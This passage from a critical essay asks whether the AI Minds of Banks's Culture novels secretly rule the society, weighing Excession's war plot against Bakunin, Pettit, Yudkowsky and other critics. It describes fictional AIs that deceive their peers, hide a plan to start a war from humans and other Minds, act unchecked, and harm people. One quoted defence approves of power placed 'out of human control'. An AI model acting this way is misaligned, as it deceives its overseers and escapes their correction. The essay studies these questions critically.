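Kara.Reviews calls the plotters a faction, and TV Tropes calls them "rogue Minds". Both terms imply that the plotters belonged to a larger body that had not agreed to their plan.

The plotters behaved more like a faction breaking the rules than like hidden rulers. A government may hide a war plan from its enemies and its voters, but the ministers in charge of the war usually know about it. The plotters hid theirs from other members of the Interesting Times Gang. At Pittance, their agent had to deceive the warships because it could not command them. *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism* (Damnjanović, 2023), a study of the Culture's politics, quotes a conversation from *The Player of Games* in which an official of Azad asks whether he could buy a fleet of warships in the Culture. The visitor replies that Culture ships are sentient. "You could certainly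 try telling a ship what to do", he says, but he doubts the official would get very far.

The committee report on "allowed subterfuges" that followed the Azad affair suggests that the Culture also had rules for emergencies. Those rules are very unlikely to have let anyone help an enemy steal a Culture fleet. If they had, the plotters could have told the Gang what they were doing. Schmitt might object that no committee can foresee every emergency, and the Excession supports his point. But the plotters themselves created the emergency at Pittance by helping with the theft.

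Even the Attitude Adjuster, which was betraying its own peers, seems to have accepted that a ship should not use force on its own authority. It complained that the Killing Time was doing so. By the same standard, the plot was illegitimate too.

American history has a similar case. In 1962 the heads of the US armed forces proposed staging attacks and blaming them on Cuba as a pretext for invading the island, but the Kennedy administration rejected the plan. The proposal was appalling, but it does not show that generals secretly ruled the United States, because they needed permission and did not get it. The plotters in *Excession* never asked for permission, which suggests that they expected to be refused.

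The faction reading is at least right that the Minds are not a single ruler with a single will. They disagreed about the Affront, lied to one another and finally killed one another. The claim that "the Minds" started the war has to account for the other Minds that did so much to stop it.

### Oligarchs who police one another

Rulers can also quarrel among themselves, and the members of an oligarchy, a small ruling group, often guard against any one of them becoming too powerful. In 1355, the doge of Venice, the city's elected head of state, plotted to make himself its prince, and a committee of nobles called the Council of Ten had him beheaded. This showed that no one man ruled Venice, but it kept power in the hands of the nobles and left ordinary Venetians no freer to govern themselves than before.

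The defeat of the war plot may have been something similar. Some Minds went too far, and other Minds stopped and apparently punished them. Citizens at large had no part in it. The Cuban plan was different in an important way, because the American generals answered to a president whom voters had elected and could remove. Humans in the Culture benefited from the rivalry between Minds, but they could not rely on it. If the suspicious Minds had decided that the plotters were right, nobody else would have been in a position to object.

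The novel also suggests that some Minds have more influence than others. In another passage that Damnjanović quotes, a ship called the Fate Amenable to Change has made its first observations of the Excession, and other Minds have "very forcefully advised" it not to go any further. The ship is free in theory to disobey, but it feels that it has to accept the advice of those who know better. Banks calls this collective responsibility, "also known as sharing the blame". Similarly, when an agent in *Use of Weapons* mentions her orders, her companion reminds her that they have only "agreed-on courses of action".

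A group can rule without issuing commands if nobody dares to ignore its advice. But independent people also take advice in emergencies, and a hospital doctor may defer to a specialist without being ruled by them. The Fate Amenable to Change had good reason to listen because it was dealing with something dangerous that no one understood. The passage shows that a Mind's reputation can restrict what other Minds do, but it is less clear how far this would go if they strongly disagreed.

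Norman argues more broadly for seeing the Minds as a state. They handle the Culture's health care, security and military defence, and they can observe every part of its habitats. In his view, people overlook this state because its technology has become part of their surroundings. He adds that the same surveillance could support a repressive regime if the Minds wanted one. Damnjanović disagrees that the Culture is a state, because it has no fixed territory, formal government or apparatus of coercion, and its machines mostly coordinate. But she says that *Excession* "somewhat" undermines the idea that everyone affected gets a vote.

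Their disagreement weakens the case for an oligarchy. The Minds clearly have the means to rule together, but the plot does not show them doing so. They never agreed as a group to fight the Affront, and most did not know that anyone was trying to arrange it. Nor did they overrule a human decision. Other Minds dealt with the crisis partly because only they knew about it and could act in time, much as the train passengers nearest a fire may put it out without asking everyone else aboard.

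This excuse would be less convincing if the same passengers were always the only ones who knew about fires, had all the extinguishers and investigated one another whenever a fire looked suspicious. The plot is therefore consistent with an oligarchy, but proving one would take more evidence, such as citizens voting to see the Gang's messages and the Minds refusing to show them.

### Ruling and acting unchecked

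People who say the plot exposes the Culture's rulers may mean that one Mind rules the Culture, that the Minds rule it together, or that nobody rules it but some members can act unchecked. The evidence for each claim is very different.

There is almost no evidence of a single dictator. No Mind in the novel can command the others. The Gang threw out its first coordinator for being boring, which subjects cannot usually do to a dictator. The Sleeper Service came closest to having the necessary force, but it did not use its fleet to take over the Culture.

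The case for joint rule by the Minds is better but incomplete. Minds chose who handled the emergency, kept the discussion to themselves and dealt with the plotters without involving anyone else. An oligarchy would behave this way, but so might a few capable people in a crisis that nobody had authorised them to manage. Such a brief episode in a society thousands of years old cannot show whether the Minds normally govern like this.

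The plot supports the claim that some members of the Culture can act unchecked much more strongly than the claim that it has hidden rulers. A small number of Minds nearly took the whole Culture to war, and no one had the job of stopping them. The Sleeper Service secretly built a war fleet, and the Grey Area kept reading minds despite the taboo. None of these ships needed to rule the Culture to do what it did.

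Other Minds stopped the plotters, but only after the fleet was gone and the caretaker at Pittance was dead, and the Killing Time found the plotters' agent partly by luck. The plot's failure therefore doesn't show that the Culture had a reliable check on such plots. A reliable check needs someone whose duty is to look for them, who can find out about them in time and who is strong enough to intervene. The Culture had many Minds that were strong enough, but it seems to have relied on chance and their consciences for the rest.

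This conclusion isn't much more comforting than the discovery of a secret government. Citizens who discovered a secret government would at least know whom to resist, but they have no particular ruler to remove if any of a vast number of Minds might start a war because it has lost patience with a neighbour.

Some members of the Culture also have much more freedom to act unchecked than others. Contact may follow a human who goes off to rule a backward planet. The plotters had a far more ambitious plan for the Affront, but no one followed them until they had given away a fleet.

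## Are the Culture's humans citizens or pets?

Even without the war plot, critics who think the Minds rule the Culture can argue from ordinary life that its citizens live much like well-loved dogs. Minds run the ships and most of the habitats, keep everyone safe and supply almost anything people ask for, and they do it so well that nobody needs a human for any of it.

### Passengers, pets and parasites

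In his 1994 essay, Banks himself wrote that humans and independent drones are unnecessary for running starships and "have a status somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The line comes from a passage about travel and concerns who does the work on a ship, though out of context it looks like an admission that the Culture's humans are pets. Banks does not extend it to Orbitals, where most people live. He also gives drones the same status as humans, so he was not ranking machines in general above people.

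The line is a joke, and passenger, pet and parasite describe different relationships. A passenger wants to get somewhere, an owner keeps a pet for company, and a parasite's host would be better off without it. But the joke depends on an imbalance that exists well beyond starships, since humans could hardly keep their present lives without the Minds, who could manage without them.

Being unnecessary does not make someone a pet. Hospital patients do nothing to run the hospital and depend on people who know far more than they do, but they can refuse treatment and go home. People in the Culture decide for themselves where to live, whether to have children and when to die, which a pet's owner normally decides for it. By Banks's account, women ovulate at will, and people who don't want to die at the usual age can choose biological immortality, have a machine take over their personality, or go into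 storage until something interesting happens.

### Horza's charge

The charge that machines rule the Culture appears in the first Culture novel. Karin Kross retells the scene in Reactor's *The Culture Reread* (2018), a commentary on the series. Horza, a shape-changing spy for the Idirans, visits the cell of Perosteck Balveda, a Special Circumstances agent they have captured. He tells her that the Idirans are on the side of life, however many people they kill. The Idirans have just dropped fusion bombs on several cities, which undermines his claim. "You're ruled by your machines", he says, and he expects the Minds to notice one day "how wasteful and inefficient" their humans are.

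Horza works for the Idirans but doesn't much admire them. A reader's review by stephilica quotes a passage in which he sees in their religion the same "life-constricting forces" that he despises in the Culture. He still prefers the Idirans because they rely on themselves and not on machines. Since he objects to dependence itself, his objection would still apply if every Mind were perfectly kind.

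The Kara.Reviews review of *Consider Phlebas* reads the end of the novel as Banks's reply. Horza loses everything he cares about in a failed attempt to steal a stranded Mind. The Culture rescues the Mind and installs it in a ship, and the Mind names itself after him. This is generous to an enemy, and it hardly suggests that the Mind thinks of humans as waste. Five centuries later, in *Excession*, the Minds still have not got rid of their humans. Horza's prediction therefore looks wrong, but he could still be right about who is in charge.

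A Reactor reader calls the pets comparison "nonsense" because the Culture's AIs consistently respect people's personal autonomy, unlike many of the societies the Culture meets. This is a good objection to calling the humans pets but a weaker one to saying they are ruled, because a government can leave people alone in their private lives and still decide everything else.

### Their language and their drugs

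The critic Alan Jacobs wrote in The New Atlantis in 2009 that Minds "govern the worlds" of the Culture, and he explains how they might do it so easily. He thinks they hold all the power. They monitor every inhabitant "to ensure contentment", although they seem to stop when someone asks for privacy. Jacobs pays particular attention to Marain, the Culture's language, which he says the Minds invented to shape how its speakers think.

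His evidence comes from *The Player of Games*. Gurgeh, a Culture citizen and expert games player, spends months in the Empire of Azad speaking almost nothing but the local language, and a drone notices that his personality is changing. After speaking Marain again for some time, he finds himself playing the empire's strategy game "as the Culture", with authority spread across the board instead of arranged in ranks.

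Jacobs connects this with the Chelgrian civil war, which the Minds failed to foresee. He wonders how beings that can run an Orbital of thirty billion people could get a foreign society so wrong. Either Banks was being careless, he says, or the Minds can manage only those who "speak their language and use their drugs". If the second explanation is right, the Culture is peaceful partly because the Minds have trained its people to be easy to govern.

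A simpler explanation is that comfortable people may be predictable whatever language they speak. The residents of an Orbital have very little to fight over, while the Chelgrians had lived under a harsh caste system and had old grievances to avenge.

The phrase "their drugs" is also slightly misleading, because most Culture people release mood-altering chemicals from glands they control at will. Banks says these chemicals aren't addictive, and he thinks they help to keep society honest. If everyone chose to spend most of their time drugged, the Culture would know that something was badly wrong with ordinary life and would, he hopes, improve it. He makes a similar argument about changing sex, which a person can do over about a year without outside technology. If a society treated one sex better, more and more people would choose to belong to it, and the imbalance would create pressure for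 reform.

These are clever ways for people to influence a society without holding office, but they work only if people can still feel unhappy. If someone had designed the population to be content with whatever it got, nobody would take refuge in drugs and there would be no warning.

Marain does not seem to have done that. Not everyone in the Culture speaks it, and those who do can still find fault with their society. In a conversation that Norman quotes, Gurgeh complains to a drone before leaving home that "the individual is obsolete", and says life is comfortable because people don't matter. The Minds failed if they meant Marain to make such complaints impossible to think, as Newspeak, the official language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, was supposed to do.

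A defender might also say that every society shapes its members. Children everywhere learn a language and manners long before they can judge either. The Culture shapes its members deliberately. Banks writes that its education teaches people how lucky they are and how many others, no less worthy, are still suffering. Depriving a child of education counts as maltreatment, and people close to the family may then supervise the child's upbringing, usually with a Mind's help and after a small vote. Many democracies also make schooling compulsory and use it to teach their own values.

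Shaping people is therefore not enough to make them pets. It also matters who shapes them and whether they can later change the method. Voters can demand a new school curriculum, and the Culture's citizens could presumably vote to change theirs. A language that far more intelligent beings designed to influence thought would be harder to revise, because its speakers would first have to notice the influence.

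### "No Mind ever harms a person"

Jacobs is wrong that "No Mind ever harms a person", a claim he makes to reassure readers that the Culture has no equivalent of HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In *Excession*, the Grey Area tortures a retired soldier to death, and the plotters' scheme leads to the death of the caretaker at Pittance. The Attitude Adjuster, which Jacobs lists among his favourite ship names, helps the raiders there.

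The claim also fails in *Look to Windward*, which Jacobs discusses at length. The Mind that runs Masaq' Orbital in that novel was once a warship, the Lasting Damage. According to Fandom's *Masaq' orbital*, it had to destroy three of the Culture's own Orbitals in the Idiran War, killing several thousand humans. Afterwards it felt so indebted to humans that it vowed to protect the people of Masaq' with its own life.

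Jacobs could make the narrower claim that Minds, unlike HAL, do not turn on the people in their own care. The Grey Area's victim was a foreigner, and the Mind that betrayed the caretaker was not the one protecting him. But this would be little comfort to a citizen, who cannot choose which other Minds take an interest in him.

The correction also doesn't help those who say that the Minds don't rule. Jacobs asks what would happen if a Mind of nearly infinite power became sadistic, and decides that "it doesn't bear thinking of". Banks had explored this possibility thirteen years earlier with the Grey Area, which the other Minds shun but do not stop.

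The Masaq' Hub is a better guide to how an ordinary Mind regards humans. When its residents become desperate for concert seats, they start trading favours, such as going camping with people they can't stand, and so reinvent money. The Hub finds this "wonderfully, bizarrely, romantically barbaric". It sounds like an owner amused by a pet, but it lets the residents keep trading, and it has promised to die for them, which few owners would promise for a pet.

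### The dystopian reading

Boris the Brave (2025), in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, goes much further than Jacobs. His essay, which also appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, responds to people who recommend the Culture as a hopeful picture of superintelligent machines. He calls his method "oppositional reading", meaning deliberately interpreting novels against their obvious sense. He also refuses to explain anything in the novels by saying the story needed it. The essay is lively, but it mixes what the novels show with his guesses about what must lie behind it.

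He begins by observing that the Culture's trillions of citizens are strangely alike, even though they come from several species. Gurgeh is considered odd because he is competitive and bored, yet he shares nearly all of the Culture's values and would hardly stand out on Earth. There seem to be no sociopaths, so the Culture has to recruit an outsider when it needs one.

Banks partly agrees. His essay mentions the "relative homogeneity" of people on an average Orbital, though he mainly means that there are few children or visibly old people. But he says that some people are antisocial enough to leave the Culture, and that Contact employs a few of them, especially in Special Circumstances. A commenter on Boris the Brave's essay points to the long quarrel over cable cars on Masaq' as another sign of variety.

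Boris the Brave explains the uniformity by proposing that someone has carefully controlled the population, probably by changing its genes. Norman confirms the genetic changes, saying that the Culture has altered its citizens to remove some antisocial and prejudiced traits. He also cites a 2008 exchange in which a reader asked Banks how humanity could become like the Culture. Banks answered that people would probably have to modify themselves genetically, because wealth alone would not make them civilised.

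It is much less certain that the Minds imposed these changes. Banks describes earlier ages in which people chose to alter themselves or their children. If parents made most of the decisions, the Culture's humans are more like the children of ambitious families than like pets bred by their owners. Children born with the changes had no say in them, but that is true of any child's genes.

The argument about birth rates is almost entirely conjecture. Someone with the Culture's technology could raise an army of clones and teach them all to think alike. Nobody has overrun the Culture this way, so Boris the Brave concludes that the Minds must prevent it, but he cites no scene in which they do. Banks says only that by convention each person has one child and that the population grows slowly. Perhaps a Hub would refuse to help raise a clone army, or perhaps hardly anyone wants one.

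Boris the Brave also thinks the Minds are stuck with the values of the Culture's founders. He infers this from some apparent inconsistencies in their behaviour. The Minds interfere abroad half-heartedly, won't create simulated people although they could, and refuse to Sublime, which means leaving the physical universe for another kind of existence, as advanced civilisations in the series often do. In the novels, though, Banks explains that Minds avoid such simulations because the simulated people could suffer.

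The theory of fixed values also doesn't easily explain the Peace faction, whose ships and habitats broke away over whether to fight at all. Even if the founding values survived unchanged, humans probably helped choose them. Banks writes that other AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for "virtually all" of its history, which implies that people designed the first ones. Living humans would then be subject to their ancestors' choices as well as to the Minds, much like citizens under an old constitution that nobody can amend.

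Boris the Brave is not a reliable guide to *Excession*. He writes that the Culture destroys Minds that go rogue, and treats this as proof that the older Minds rule by strength and monitoring. But he admitted to a commenter that the AI he used to remind himself of the plot had invented a ship, and that he would not go back to the novel to check. The story fits his theory poorly, because nobody destroys the Grey Area and the monitoring missed the Sleeper Service's fleet.

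### Genar-Hofoen's choice

Genar-Hofoen's wish to become an Affronter is the best answer in *Excession* to both the pets comparison and the claim of uniformity. The Culture's upbringing, genes and language had produced a man who preferred torturers to his own people. He got the Affronter body he wanted and, unlike a pet, was free to go and live with neighbours the Culture disapproved of.

People in the Culture can also leave it, or stay and refuse what a Mind wants. When Dajeil refused to see Genar-Hofoen, the Sleeper Service could have forced her, but it pleaded with her instead, treating her as a person whose consent mattered.

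Genar-Hofoen's new body is less clear evidence of independence, because it was a reward from Special Circumstances that he could not have given himself. Patients on Earth need surgeons too, and a man refused by one Mind could presumably ask another. But these freedoms all depend on some machine being willing to help, except for the changes a body can make unaided. The Culture's humans seem to get that help nearly always, but they have no way to insist on it.

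Genar-Hofoen's choice to become an Affronter changed only his own life. It gave him no more say in whether the Culture would go to war with them.

### An extra lion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, accepts in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) that the Culture means well and that its people are mostly happy, but he objects that the Minds "usurp the role of main character". He compares the Culture with Narnia, C. S. Lewis's fantasy world, in which four children are supposed to defeat the White Witch but the great lion Aslan does it for them. He says the Minds displace the Culture's humans in the same way.

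Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine the same technology, long life, wealth and freedom without any Minds, and suggests they would prefer it. An imaginary opponent replies that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the rest. Yudkowsky answers that the opponent has then admitted the Minds are a necessary evil, accepted for the sake of everything else. This inference is a little hasty, since someone may need doctors to be healthy without thinking of doctors as an evil. But the thought experiment does separate the pleasures of living in the Culture from the pleasure of living under Minds, which the Culture's admirers tend to treat as the same thing.

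Yudkowsky's deeper complaint is that "the humans need to be needed" and the Minds don't need them. Contact is supposed to help by giving people good works to do. He thinks this fails because a Mind could do any of these jobs better "in a flash", and because rescuing victims can't give life a lasting purpose if there might one day be no one left to rescue. He would like people to grow gradually into Minds. Otherwise, he says, a society should either keep superintelligences out of its people's way or change their emotions so that living alongside far more capable Minds doesn't trouble them.

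Yudkowsky offers that last suggestion as a cure, but it is very close to what Boris the Brave suspects the Minds have already done, which is awkward for the critics as a group. If the Culture's humans are born with little desire to run things, they may not be missing anything they want. Asking them would do little to settle whether this makes their position acceptable or worse, since they would all say they were fine.

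*Excession* should have been Yudkowsky's best evidence, because the Minds play out its main events with hardly any human help. But he refuses to count it as part of the series because of Subliming. In the comments below his essay, he asks why neither the Culture nor the Idirans Sublimed to win their war if civilisations could become vastly more intelligent so easily. Other readers reply that it wouldn't have helped, because those who Sublime stop caring about this universe. The dispute is about whether Banks's universe is consistent, and it has little bearing on what humans do in it.

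One of Yudkowsky's critics, who posts as conscious bob, replies that people join and leave the Culture all the time, that many seek status by applying to Contact, and that anyone sentient can claim equal status. He also rejects the comparison with Narnia, because Aslan created that world and the Minds are not gods. These are fair points about how the Culture values people, but they don't answer Yudkowsky's complaint that it doesn't need them.

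Another commenter has a better reply, from *Look to Windward*. The composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write music as good as his. It says it could, but that this takes nothing away from him, any more than a helicopter spoils the achievement of climbing a mountain. People still enjoy playing chess against one another even though computers can beat them all. This is convincing for music, games and climbing, where people care about doing the thing themselves. It is less convincing for a rescue, because a climber with a broken leg would rather be taken down by the helicopter than by an amateur who wants the challenge.

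Yudkowsky also overlooks that the Sleeper Service needed one particular human, Genar-Hofoen, because no Mind could have made peace with Dajeil in his place. This shows real attachment, but people are attached to particular dogs too, so it doesn't rule out the comparison to pets.

### Preferring to be governed well

Some readers are happy to admit that the Minds are in charge. One person who replied to Yudkowsky argues that humans do need the Minds to protect them from people who crave power and military glory, because such people have wrecked every human civilisation so far. Another admirer of the Culture says that if his life depended on a chess game against Garry Kasparov, he would let a computer choose the moves.

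An archived encyclopedia article, *The Culture*, quotes a commentator who makes the same case in terms of political theory. The commentator writes that Banks gave all power to the Minds because a liberal anarchy was possible only if he placed what is best in humans "beyond corruption, which means out of human control".

This defence is stronger than it may sound to people who value self-government. Most people want to be safe and healthy and to live as they like, and no human government has provided these things nearly as well as the Minds do. Critics also have to say what would replace the Minds, since Azad ruled itself without them and was a brutal empire.

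But anyone who defends the Culture by saying that humans are better off when the Minds govern agrees with Horza and Jacobs that the Minds govern, and disagrees only about whether this is bad. "Out of human control" makes the same claim as the critics, but with approval. Someone who relies on this defence cannot also answer the critics by saying that nobody rules the Culture, or that its citizens decide things by voting.

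The citizens' equality also rests on the Minds' goodwill. In a MetaFilter discussion, *The Culture represents the place we might hope to get to*, one participant describes the Minds as everyone's older siblings but finds it hard not to see the rest of the Culture as something like their pets. The participant says the Culture is egalitarian "because the Minds want it to be so". Unlike pets, its people have votes and private lives, and they can leave. But they could not keep their votes or private lives if the Minds decided to take them away, and they would need a ship to leave.

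## Can a society run by Minds be an anarchy?

People who admire the Minds as good governors have given up the claim that the Culture is an anarchy. Those who still call it one accept that Minds run nearly everything, so they have the harder task of showing that the Minds can do this without ruling people.

Norman takes his definition of anarchy from George Woodcock, a historian of anarchism, for whom it means "the state of being without a ruler". An anarchy in this sense can be highly organised, with hospitals and timetables, provided that nobody has the authority to force that organisation on anyone else.

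### Why life in space favours anarchy

Banks based his case for anarchy on the difficulty of controlling people who live in space. In his 1994 essay, he wrote that power on a planet depends on territory, and a state can surround a rebellious district and cut it off. A siege achieves little in space because a ship or habitat has to supply almost all its own needs, and many ships and habitats can simply leave. The state can still attack, because life support is fragile and there is a vacuum outside, but it then destroys the people and industry it wanted to keep. Killing rebels also creates more of them, and Banks reckoned that a regime that kills a hundred will usually face two or three hundred by the end of the day.

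He admitted that the rebels might lose, and assumed that they had lost before. But they only have to win once. If each revolt had a one-in-ten chance of success, for example, the chance that at least one of twenty-two succeeded would be about 90 per cent. This optimistically assumes that rulers learn nothing from earlier revolts and that a habitat never loses its freedom once it has won it.

Inside each habitat, by contrast, Banks expected that people would have to cooperate closely, because they would rely on one another and on the same machines to stay alive. He summed up the result as "socialism within, anarchy without", and thought it would emerge in the long run whatever kind of economy the settlers started with.

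The Culture of the novels fits the second half of the phrase well. Norman quotes a passage from *Surface Detail* (2010) which describes it as having "no centre, no nexus, no home planet", and says that any one General Systems Vehicle could rebuild the whole civilisation. An enemy or a would-be emperor therefore has no capital to seize. The Peace faction also left just before a major war, taking its ships and habitats, and Banks mentions no attempt to stop it. By contrast, the United States fought a civil war to prevent eleven states from leaving.

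The argument holds better for some citizens than for others. Banks says that breaking away is easiest for ships and mobile habitats, and almost all the hollowed-out asteroids have engines. But most people live on Orbitals, which stay in orbit around a star where anyone can find them. Gillis agrees with Banks about space and adds that its size and the limits of relativity restrict anyone's control over it. In the novels, though, ships travel many thousands of times faster than light, so distance protects people much less than it would in reality.

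A more serious limitation is that "anarchy without" describes only how habitats deal with one another. Scholars of international relations likewise call the world anarchic because no government stands above its states, though some of those states are dictatorships. A ship that no outsider can coerce might still have a tyrant on board. And since a ship is its Mind's body, the ship's independence may belong only to the Mind and not to the passengers.

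"Socialism within" was supposed to prevent this, but it depended on people needing one another. Humans and machines presumably did when the early settlers were struggling together to survive. By the time of the novels, the Minds no longer need the humans who depend on them, so something other than the mutual dependence Banks relied on must be keeping the Culture equal.

### Administration without government

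Banks's later comments suggest what that might be. When Roberts asked him in 2010 whether it mattered to the Culture that people could control their technology, he said the technology was "absolutely at the command of the humans", and also of the drones and Minds. He meant machinery that cannot think or feel, as distinct from the Minds. He had told an audience that he liked to check his email when he wanted to, and in the Culture nobody has to work for a living, so nobody has to put up with feeling that the machines are in control.

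This is a useful answer to Horza's charge that machines rule the Culture, because he lumps the factories, which are tools, together with the Minds, which are fellow citizens. But Banks didn't say that humans command the Minds, or what happens when a human and a Mind want the same machinery to do different things. In the dispute over cable cars, the Masaq' Hub refused to build what a resident wanted, then generously lent the resident the means to build it, but the loan was still the Hub's decision.

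Ken MacLeod told Liptak, in *Interview with Ken MacLeod about Iain M. Banks*, that when Banks first described the Culture to him, he replied that it was communism in Marx's sense, a society of abundance "without classes, the state, or money". Banks came to agree, though MacLeod doubts that this affected the books. Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels had predicted that under socialism the government of persons would give way to the administration of things, which fairly describes a Hub's ordinary work. The Minds are not a ruling class in the Marxist sense either, because they don't live off anyone else's labour. But a group that exploits nobody may still make all the important decisions, and a theory focused on exploitation could easily miss that.

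The French political scientist Yannick Rumpala examines this arrangement using anarchist theory in *Artificial intelligences and political organization* (2012). He describes the Culture as a civilisation based on anarchist principles, in which intelligent machines do most of the work of managing common affairs and everyone else is free for spiritual pursuits or fun. He finds real similarities between Banks's vision and anarchist thought, but concludes that the various anarchist traditions are "in a way outdistanced" by the problems the novels raise. He connects some of these problems with the growing use of automated systems to regulate social life.

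The traditional anarchist safeguards against administrators becoming rulers assume that somebody else can do the administrators' work. Anarchists have tried rotating jobs, sending delegates whom their electors can recall, and teaching everyone enough to take a turn. But an Orbital's residents couldn't take over from their Hub the way members of a commune can take over from its bookkeeper. They could replace it only with another machine. The Culture does have a rota, but the humans on it take turns at a job with little power.

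Norman thinks the Minds perform many of the functions of a state, but he also gives some of the best reasons to doubt that they are masters. They mostly step in when a dispute arises and otherwise leave people alone. They also ask for no taxes or services in return, which would be unusual for a state. The critic David Farnell calls the Culture a minarchy, a society with minimal government. Norman considers the term but decides that it doesn't fully capture the Culture.

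The Culture's clearest use of force against its citizens is the slap-drone, which follows a murderer only to prevent another murder. Heath observes that a society with enough drones to supervise people constantly hardly needs a criminal justice system. Using slap-drones need not amount to government, since most anarchists would let a community defend itself against a murderer, and being followed by a drone is milder than prison.

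Norman also asks whether the machines are exploited, since they do all the chores. He answers that they are free to stop. A drone in *The Hydrogen Sonata* spends centuries building sand sculptures in a desert, and a Mind can look after an Orbital with a small part of its attention. This is a good answer to the worry about exploitation, but it means that humans depend entirely on volunteers. Volunteers also crew most of Britain's lifeboats, and nobody thinks they rule the sailors they rescue. But sailors can join a lifeboat crew and towns can train new volunteers, while humans in the Culture can't take over the Minds' work in the same way.

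### Bakunin's bootmaker

Everyone relies on people who know more than they do, so relying on a Mind does not by itself make someone its subject. The Russian revolutionary Mikhail Bakunin explained in *What is Authority*, a passage he wrote in 1870, how an anarchist can defer to an expert without obeying a master. He defers to the bootmaker about boots and to the engineer about canals or railways, but he lets neither impose on him. He keeps the right to criticise and check what they tell him, compares the answers of several experts, and has absolute faith in no one. Such authority is "mutual, temporary, and, above all, voluntary", because each person directs others in some matters and takes direction in others.

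Bakunin was arguing against government by scientists. He imagined an academy of the most learned people alive making laws purely out of love of truth, and thought the result would be monstrous. Their knowledge would always be incomplete, and the public would obey laws it revered without understanding. Power would also corrupt the academy, which would end up making people more stupid so that they kept needing it. He was sure that no "universal man" who had mastered every science existed, but he thought that if one appeared and tried to use his knowledge to impose his authority, society would have to drive him out.

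A Mind is among the closest things in fiction to this universal man. Bakunin was writing about human beings, more than a century before the first Culture novel, so applying his test to Minds extends it to a case he never considered.

An Orbital's Hub does quite well on everyday matters. Residents can ignore its opinion, and if they distrust its advice they can ask another Mind. They can also check much of its work without understanding how it is done. Just as someone who can't make a boot can tell when it pinches, a resident with no idea how a Hub organises millions of journeys will notice if the transport doesn't come.

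The Hub does worse on reciprocity. A bootmaker needs a doctor when he is ill, and the doctor needs boots, so neither can look down on the other for long. A Hub has little reason to ask its residents about anything except their own wishes. The Culture does consult the human Referers of *Consider Phlebas*, but there are very few of them.

The plotters who tricked the Affront into war fail Bakunin's standard almost completely. Nobody outside the plot could criticise the plan, seek a second opinion or decline to take part, because nobody else knew about it. If the plot had worked, citizens would have seen their side win a quick war against an aggressor, and the result would have given them no reason to complain.

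Bakunin would presumably have sent the plotters into exile, one of the choices errant machines have in Banks's essay. He would not have had to expel every Mind, because he objected to the universal man only if that man tried to impose his authority. Bakunin's claim that privilege depraves everyone who has it is less clearly right. The Masaq' Hub, which has promised to die for its residents, seems to be an exception. The plotters fit his theory better, because they had apparently come to believe that their judgement was too good to need checking.

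### A kindly master

The Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit sets a stricter test. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he continues his long defence of an idea of freedom that he traces to ancient Rome, where the free person, or *liber*, was someone without a master. A slave with a kind master might do as he pleased all day, but he still wasn't free, because he could do so only if his master let him. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it.

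Pettit's account of how a person can be dominated starts with single choices. A choice is a set of options that exclude one another, cover all the possibilities and are up to the person choosing. To take a case he does not discuss, suppose a resident of an Orbital can stay at home, move to another habitat or leave the Culture. The Hub would gladly help with any of these, but it also controls the traffic, so the resident can leave only as long as the Hub allows it. On Pettit's view, even if the Hub would never close the exits, it dominates this choice unless something can stop it from closing them.

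A defender can reply that other Minds would stop it, and they probably would, because the Culture disapproves of imprisoning people. But the residents would then depend on the goodwill of other Minds for their freedom, and they can't control those Minds either. Similarly, a slave whose master cares what the neighbours think is safer but still a slave, particularly if all the neighbours own slaves too.

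A more general objection is that Pettit's test is too hard for any society to pass. Any large enough group of people could gang up on one of its members, and any army could turn on its own country. If the mere ability to interfere makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free, and it seems unfair to single out the Culture.

Human armies, however, depend on the people they might oppress. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in 1920, German workers went on strike, many officials refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. The Culture's humans could not do this to the Minds, because their work is a hobby and the Minds don't need it. The humans depend on the Minds, who need almost nothing from them in return.

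Another reply is that the Minds dominate humans without making them less free. *Super-AI*, a Charles Sturt University news article, reports an argument of this kind by Professor Luck, a philosopher there, about living under an artificial intelligence far more benevolent, powerful and intelligent than humans. Luck doesn't claim that this would be good, only that a loss of freedom wouldn't be what made it bad, as long as the AI was "the right kind of agent". Such an AI would have to give people as much freedom as possible while keeping enough power to interfere for the right reasons.

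An ordinary Hub may well be that kind of agent, and this is probably the best reply to Pettit in defence of life on an Orbital. But the Culture has many Minds, and the plotters were not trying to maximise their fellow citizens' freedom, though from the outside they looked like any other respectable Mind. If people are free only under the right kind of Mind, they need some way to tell which kind they have.

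The plotters also went further than domination by using their power. In an earlier book, *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interfering with their choice, along with removing or replacing those options. The plotters would have misrepresented the options of anyone who voted on the war by hiding the possibility of dealing with the Minds who had arranged the theft.

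The plotters interfered with the stolen warships in the same way. But Minds can resist other Minds much better than humans can, as the Killing Time showed. Pettit suggests that free people should be able to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Minds can more or less do this among themselves. Plenty of humans in the Culture are cheerfully rude to Minds too, but their confidence depends on the Minds' good nature, and Pettit is asking whether they would have reason to be afraid without it.

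Pettit is not an anarchist. He would remedy domination with a government whose decisions people can contest and partly control through laws, courts and elections. The Culture has ballots but no laws or courts. It could therefore be an anarchy, with nobody entitled to give orders, and still contain a great deal of domination. This should trouble anarchists especially, since most of them want to get rid of masters as well as governments.

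### An anarchist's objections

Gillis is troubled by it, though he likes much about the Culture. He agrees that people who can make whatever they want don't need private property beyond the things they are using. He thinks that aggression becomes very difficult when anyone can record it and publish the recording, and that decentralised societies respond better to local conditions than hierarchies do.

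He also accepts the Culture's foreign policy, including its habit of conspiring to start wars. He judges actions by their consequences, and he is willing to take the Culture "at their word" that it does more good than bad. This is surprisingly trusting for an anarchist. Bakunin, for example, would not have accepted even a bootmaker's word on the quality of the boots he made. The war plotters were also hiding the facts that anyone would need to judge their results.

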